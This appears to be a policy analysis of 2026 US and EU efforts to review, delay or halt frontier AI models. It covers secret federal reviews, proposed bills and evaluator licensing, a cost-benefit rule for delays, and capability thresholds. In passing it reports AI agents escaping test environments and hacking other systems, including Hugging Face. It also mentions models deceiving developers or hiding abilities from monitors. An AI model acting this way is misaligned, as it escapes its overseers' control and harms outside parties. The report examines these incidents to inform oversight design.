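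GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not need this treatment by OpenAI's own standards, because it fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber ability in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks for an attack, but did not complete a working attack without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that as one reason for a phased release. The officials seem to have compared Sol with Mythos and been worried by the comparison.

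While the preview continued, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

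However, OpenAI said government leaders had given it a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The company opened the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during weeks of talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The changes may have fixed real weaknesses in the safeguards, but neither side has described them, so outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

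Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also released its leading model, Grok 4.5, to the public that week, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). SpaceXAI's rivals could not know how the government's standards applied to that model, because the threshold for a covered model is secret.

Lutnick's role in both episodes does not match the order, which gives the NSA the decision on covered models and Commerce only a consultative role through NIST. Companies still had to satisfy him because his department had the export-control powers and the testing staff.

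### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark, with good reason, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the government, and developers could use it to train models to pass. But the order does not classify the framework itself. The framework's rules on confidentiality, how long the government keeps access and who may become a trusted partner could be public without revealing how to attack anything. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to broadcast the document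 just because it was unclassified.

The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that weren't invited did not learn the rules, which may help the largest developers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology.

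Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the meeting also covered open-source models, but gave no details. It was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its June release. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it might even stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

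Administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The order's framework gives the government access to covered models that developers choose to submit. The senior NSA official's request for access to all AI models, which DiMolfetta reported, would in effect remove both the threshold and the developer's choice. An intelligence agency might want this access for reasons other than testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

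### Reviews since July

Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, Forlini reports. The next confirmed review was of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Altman called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, "But we of course did it," in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level, which Sol had not reached. OpenAI released it on September 3, initially to a limited set of organizations, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most powerful cyber abilities remained restricted to trusted testers. OpenAI therefore expected to open Astra to most customers faster than it had opened Sol, even though Astra was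 more dangerous. This could be explained by better safeguards, or by the timing of the review if officials finished their work before the launch instead of during a preview. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes its jailbreak tests, its monitoring and the isolation of its internal systems, but does not mention the government's review, its findings or any requests officials made.

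Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's June promises covered future models, so it should have given officials access to all four in advance. The order does not require the government or companies to announce reviews, so the public may never learn how officials handled these models or later competing ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

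### Whether the review is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that federal review amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the president now controls the standards that frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He concedes that no single step is licensing, but thinks the steps together are. In his view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later showed that the threat had worked.

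Commentators with different politics see the review as compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, said the events of June had confirmed its author's prediction that the order would produce involuntary preapproval. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, sees an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Tech Policy Press suggests that the companies probably decided resistance would hurt them more than compliance.

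The official position is that companies take part by choice and that the order bars mandatory licensing. The first claim accurately describes the written rules. The second goes slightly further than the text, which only rules out using one section as authority for licensing. The table compares the written rules with what a licensing law would normally contain.

| | Typical licensing law | Federal review in 2026 |
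|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Written in the law | None in the order, but Anthropic has promised cooperation on future models |
| Standard for approval | Public | Secret |
| Time limit | A deadline for the decision | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners, no limit after that |
| Penalty for going ahead | Fines or closure | None in the order, but Commerce can send an export-control letter |
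| Appeal | To a court | None in the order |

Federal review is less voluntary for some companies than for others, and it is hardly voluntary for Anthropic. Lutnick lifted a legal order partly because Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future models, and he can restore the order if the company stops cooperating.

OpenAI was under no order and had its own reasons to cooperate. Government testers might find flaws its staff had missed, and Altman had supported licensing as early as 2023. But the company had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, said publicly that it disliked the restriction, and waited for what it called a green light. This looks like government approval, even if no law required it. The evidence about Astra is weaker. It shows only that officials reviewed the model and that OpenAI found the process useful. Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but that alone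 does not show that officials could block the release.

Conner's phrase is therefore a good description of June and July, when officials decided who could use two companies' best models. It is less certain that it describes a lasting system. The clearest evidence would be the government's response if a company launched a covered model after officials had asked it to wait. If the government did nothing, the White House's claim that reviews are voluntary would be much stronger. If it sent another export-control letter, the company could ask a court whether the department had that power, though it might lose weeks of sales first.

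Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries mainly that officials could easily abuse the arrangement. Hypothetically, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model tells people about politics. A president could abuse a formal licensing system too, but a company that lost a license under a statute could normally demand a written reason and ask a judge to examine it. OpenAI had received only a request, and officials denied having made a decision.

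## Designs for a legal power to block a model

Congress could replace private letters and telephone calls with a law that states when officials may block a model and how its developer can object. OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress proposed several designs between June and October 2026, and the European Union already has a law of this kind. The designs differ mainly in who decides, how much evidence they need, and whether the model stays in use while the developer contests the decision.

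### Approval in advance or a halt afterwards

Under American drug law, a company cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective. If the agency takes an extra year, patients wait. Under a power to halt, a company can release its product when it likes, and the product stays on sale until officials find a reason to stop it. An agency as small as CAISI would probably be slow under either system, delaying safe models if its approval were required and leaving dangerous ones in use if it had only a power to halt.

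Approval in advance makes most sense for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights, because a halt ordered after release could not recall copies already downloaded. For other models, the wait for approval is a heavy burden when new versions come out so often. Anthropic released three versions of Fable within five months in 2026, and three consecutive 60-day reviews would have taken about six months.

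Sanders and Casar's bill would require final approval before release. The other main American proposals either rely on a power to halt or give the government no blocking power.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty.

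Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's paper, points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. She also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. The threat of lawsuits might persuade a company to follow CAISI's advice, but OpenAI states the principle of liability without working out the details. Khan worries most that Congress could cancel state AI laws immediately, years before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

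In a later statement, OpenAI called for shared "safety bars" that would determine when AI development should slow or stop. An evaluator that can only give advice probably could not enforce them.

Anthropic wanted a stronger government role. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, beyond what current law and the bills then in Congress provided. The company's Advanced AI Framework sets out options for that authority. In the main one, an agency would read the developer's risk reports and an independent evaluator's review, and could act on any of four grounds:

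- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

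Anthropic also lists restraints on the agency that lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to sue for each remedy, perhaps allowing it to issue temporary emergency orders that would expire unless a court upheld them. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect companies from a hostile official, but it could cause problems if an intelligence agency knew of a danger that the evaluator had missed. Officials would then have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, even if their real objection was that the evaluator was wrong.

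### Two bills in the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed design in July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without real human oversight, or a model evading control.

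The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would bind the company on delivery. Unless the danger was too imminent, the company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

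A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The secretary could not issue a final order while a hearing request was undecided, so if officials failed to decide the request, the restriction would lapse when the provisional order expired.

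The company would have much less protection in court. Judges could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. The secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The hearing would be a poor substitute for court review, because the secretary or someone the secretary appoints would run it. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

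The FRONTIER Act would also bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That ban might have prevented the Fable 5 directive, but officials could still claim another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign adversaries.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends a stricter process, in which CAISI would have to make a written finding under public criteria before the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. However, the finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm", so if a model could help start an epidemic, the bureau could not restrict it until the epidemic was under way, which would be too late. The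 Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power with court review, and would consider letting Congress override a restriction.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after a "covered incident".

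*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as creating a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower because the power applies only after an incident has occurred. Qualifying incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. They also include a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system, even if nobody is hurt. The secretary therefore could not act against a very dangerous model that had behaved well so far. The secretary might be able to restrict a popular product over a small deception, although the bill requires the response to be proportionate.

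The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how much evidence the secretary needs. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. If it disobeyed the order in the meantime, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not cover anything that happens during "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the attack, which prompted the bill, was not a covered incident. The government could answer that the exception no longer applied once the agents had escaped.

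Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the backlash

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would make blocking a model harder than the FRONTIER Act would, although both define a catastrophe almost identically. Under Anthropic's version, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

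Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. No department or official could order the suspension alone. If the Commerce Department did not ask, or the judge had not yet ruled, the company could continue.

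Ackerman criticized the thresholds in this test, but Obernolte and Trahan use the same ones, as does California's law. The thresholds exclude a great deal. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the incidents AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, both bills concern the harm a model might do next, so an agent's break-in at a small company could still be evidence of a much larger danger.

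Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is fair as to practical power, because officials stopped Fable 5 with a letter and would need a judge under the draft. But the letter's legal basis was doubtful, while the draft would give the department a narrow power that Congress had clearly granted. Whether the change is a loss depends on how much one trusts officials to use such letters well.

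Other safety advocates were angrier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, because the wording was not precise enough. It does not seem to have promised to change the test for blocking a model.

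Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had addressed details and missed the central problem. Cimino has a point, since the June framework did list going to court as one possible safeguard. But it also offered stronger options, including temporary orders before a court had ruled, and Anthropic said at the time that it wanted more authority than existing bills provided.

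In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate safety bill. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators have proposed.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

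Under the law, the Commission first asks the company for documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access through the company's programming interface or to source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

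The Commission does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so it can act earlier than American officials could under either House bill. But its power covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it everywhere else.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first serious test. Both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, and on December 4 Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research, which would mean that Europe has no power over a model until the company puts it on the market. The Commission could answer that the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks that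 stem from a model's development as well as its sale.

The table compares the six designs. Anthropic's framework is a set of options, so its column shows the main one.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | An agency, perhaps through a court | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | A federal judge | European Commission |
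| Trigger | None for blocking | Poor or missing evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Broken rules or a serious systemic risk |
| Burden of proof | Does not arise | On the agency if it must sue | On the secretary | Not stated | On the Commerce Department | On the Commission |
| If officials are silent | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Orders lapse | Requests for reconsideration fail | Release goes ahead | Model stays on sale |
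| Strongest remedy | Publication of findings | Limits on models in use | Suspension | Shutdown | Suspension | Withdrawal or recall |
| Court review | Not needed for advice | Fast-track review | After a final order | Within 60 days of an order | Before any suspension | After a decision |
| Internal use | Assessors examine it | Reports cover the riskier models | The secretary can stop it | Unclear | A judge can stop it | In dispute |

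### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Most of these designs depend on independent evaluators, because government agencies have too few people to examine every model. The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic's draft bill has the loosest rules for evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own qualifications. An AI company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator that is paid the same whatever it concludes may still hope the company will hire it again. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told reporters that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

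The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to license evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organizations for continuous assessment. The organization would report to the department and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so the company could not soften the report first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

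Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers this the most promising proposal in Congress, partly because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, another supporter, expects licensed organizations to compete by improving their methods. They will do so only if somebody notices lenient work. The department could order a repeat assessment to check an evaluator's findings, and revoke the evaluator's license if models it had approved proved inadequately safeguarded. But the bill weakens another incentive for careful work by protecting licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

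OpenAI would have CAISI certify evaluators and give grants to new ones. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies to examine, government staff might do the job faster and more independently. Anthropic's June framework allows for a public agency to eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. It also contains the best answer to the conflict of interest. A shared industry fund would pay the evaluators, and an agency would assign highly rated ones to companies at random, so an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing a particular company. The descriptions of Anthropic's October draft mention neither idea.

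### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule helps in judging these designs. Officials should delay a model when

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability that the model will cause a particular harm, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the delay would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay. C includes the company's lost sales and the losses of customers who have to wait, such as a hospital that could have used the model to find flaws in its software.

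Suppose a delay would prevent half the expected harm and cost $100 million. For a harm of $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile if p is above 20 percent:

p > $100 million ÷ ($1 billion × 0.5) = 0.2

For a harm of $100 billion, p needs to be only above 0.2 percent.

These probabilities are very hard to estimate. For the $100 billion harm, a 0.1 percent chance would be too low to justify the delay and a 1 percent chance would be five times what is needed, but no existing test can reliably distinguish the two. Officials would also have to put a money value on deaths. The rule is still useful because it shows which facts matter. The value of r, for example, depends on what happens during the delay. It may be high if engineers fix a dangerous weakness, but it is close to zero if they are only waiting for a signature. It is also low when attackers can use another model instead, as Anthropic in effect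 argued about Fable 5.

The rule also supports starting with short orders. If a delay costs $10 million a day, ten days cost $100 million and 90 days cost $900 million. The 90-day delay is justified only if the probability of the $100 billion harm is above 1.8 percent, assuming the delay would still prevent half of the harm. Officials should therefore be able to order a brief pause based on weak evidence but need better evidence to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of order work roughly this way.

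A requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to justify on these terms. A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster easily passes the rule, but a judge might not call it imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses both tests. Its evaluators assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the secretary may stop the model only if the risk is imminent. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model's risk outweighs its benefits, and the secretary might still be unable to suspend it. The bill leaves the question of when a company must correct such a problem to later regulations.

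### One model under three designs

Suppose a large American company plans to release a model on March 1 that its staff already use to write code. On February 20, the company's independent evaluator finds a way around the safeguards that would let users plan attacks on power grids. The evaluator estimates a 2 percent chance of $20 billion in damage. The company's engineers could fix the weakness in 30 days, which would cost $100 million and prevent half of the expected harm. Under the rule, the company should wait, because the $200 million in expected harm prevented (0.02 × $20 billion × 0.5) is more than the $100 million cost.

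Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would run its own evaluation and might recommend the fix. The company could release the model on March 1 anyway, as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the findings. Staff could keep using the model throughout.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluator would have to warn the Commerce Department by February 23 if it considered the risk imminent. The department would then have six days to prepare its case and persuade a judge before the planned release. The possible damage is far above $1 billion, so the ruling would probably depend on whether a 2 percent chance counts as imminent. If the judge needed more time, the company could release the model before the ruling.

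Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would face the same 72-hour limit, but the secretary could deliver a provisional order on February 24 without going to court. The order could stop the release and most internal use while letting the engineers work on the fix. If they finished on March 26 and the company applied for release that day, the secretary would have to answer by April 9. The provisional order would lapse on April 10 unless the secretary had issued a final one.

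This assumes that the evaluator and the officials call the risk imminent. If they decided that a 2 percent chance was too small to count as imminent, neither the secretary nor a judge could stop the release, even though the benefit of waiting would be twice the cost.

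## Tying the degree of control to what models can do

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could suspend a model only if they judged that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and nobody is good at making that judgment. Graduated oversight would split that judgment into smaller ones. A law would specify which powers officials gain over a model when it has particular abilities. A company with a fairly harmless model would only have to report on it, while officials could inspect, delay or halt more dangerous models.

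### If-then commitments

The approach grew out of "if-then commitments", which AI companies adopted voluntarily. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a certain ability, known as a tripwire, and to delay the model's release or further development if those protections aren't ready.

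Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give an amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could offer this model only in ways that reliably kept determined people from getting the advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to reach them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six tripwires.

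People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment to add protections when models gain dangerous abilities. Those who expect such an ability next year expect the protections then too, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. Companies also learn in advance which protections to build.

Choosing the right tripwires years ahead is hard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people in 2020 might well have promised to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers. Models have since done this or come close, and the post proposes that companies now pause as though they had made the promise. But a tripwire set early can also be too cautious. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it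 had chosen did not call for those protections, and used it to trigger further testing instead.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as its current ones |
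| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Similar protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Published reports on models' behavior and how the company monitors them |
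| Automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, security research and outside review |

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The US government's classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the company and the government are monitoring almost entirely different risks.

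In 2024, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four risk categories, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. By 2026, OpenAI's thresholds for stronger controls covered cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, according to The Cairo Review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions after the model reached the critical level for cyber ability.

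Google DeepMind called its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Its 2024 framework included one for biological or chemical weapons but let the company choose the protections case by case, which is a weaker promise than specifying them in advance.

Anthropic has also weakened its promises. In February 2026 it separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that some of the company's earlier unilateral commitments became recommendations. Anthropic's reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard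 commitments" to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

This is a good argument for putting the schedule into law, where it would bind competitors too. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

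The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is for a company to assess itself. In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace fits two years of normal progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had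 already crossed the threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

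Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it.

Anthropic can still defend its decision. To meet the policy's threshold, the pace must be double both the fastest past pace and the pace the company would expect without AI's help. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7. The policy also includes a condition, which Anthropic clarified in July, about whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.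 These distinctions are reasonable, but the company drew them while its own models were approaching the threshold. A public agency with access to the evidence Anthropic redacted should make this decision.

### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

An essay in The Cairo Review predicts that US control will grow in three stages. In the first stage, called visibility, companies report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and meet security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain access to training runs and a say in risky releases, and companies limit some model abilities to trusted users. The third, operational integration, adds secret development projects, secure facilities, and government direction of some computing capacity. The essay treats outright nationalization as a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

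The stages are more useful as a list of powers than as a timetable, because the United States has not followed their order. Claude was already in use on classified work when officials began to restrict releases in 2026, and Congress still hasn't passed a general reporting law.

The essay names four triggers that could move Washington toward operational integration or beyond:

- **A capability threshold.** A model can do something widely recognized as dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws or pursuing long research projects by itself. The pressure is greater if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
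- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- **Military dependence.** The armed forces rely on frontier models so heavily that they demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company.
- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, for example, or a rival builds frontier models into its weapons.

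Only the capability threshold depends on what the company's own model can do. Loss of visibility could reasonably lead to more inspections. Military dependence is a poor reason to control public releases, because a model doesn't become more dangerous to the public when the Pentagon needs it. A geopolitical shock could even lead officials to relax safety rules to move faster. A written schedule would at least force them to state which of these reasons they were acting on.

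### A sample ladder

The following four-step ladder is an illustration that combines powers from existing proposals. Its thresholds for weapons and automated research follow Anthropic's.

| Step | Test | Who decides | New power | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A planned training run exceeds a compute threshold | The company, subject to checks by CAISI | CAISI receives plans, test results and incident reports | The company trains nothing near the frontier for a year |
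| Security | The model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, or attack well-defended networks | CAISI, using an independent evaluator's results | Required protection of weights, and resident inspectors | Better tests show a false alarm, or equally capable models are freely available |
| Release | Expert testers get past the safeguards on such a model | The commerce secretary, with prompt court review | A delay of up to 45 days, renewable on new evidence | The repaired safeguards pass a retest, or the order expires |
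| Development | AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, or a model has escaped its controls | A judge, at the request of a panel of officials and outside scientists | Approval of each further large training run and major internal use | Six months pass without proof that the danger continues |

The more a control burdens a company, the more evidence the government needs to impose it. Reporting is a light burden, so a rough count of computing operations is enough to require it. Delaying a release requires evidence of both a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, so a company can still sell a dangerous model that has strong safeguards.

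Suppose a company reports a large training run in January. In May an evaluator finds that the finished model could help a science graduate make a known pathogen, so CAISI requires stronger security and sends in inspectors. In June testers bypass the safeguards, and the secretary delays the release. The engineers fix the weakness in 20 days, and the testers try again and fail. The delay ends, but the inspectors stay because the model still has the ability to help make a pathogen.

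The same schedule could also cover cases where the government can no longer see what a company is doing. A company that concealed a training run might face the inspections required at the security step for a year, regardless of what its model could do.

### Compute, tests and incidents

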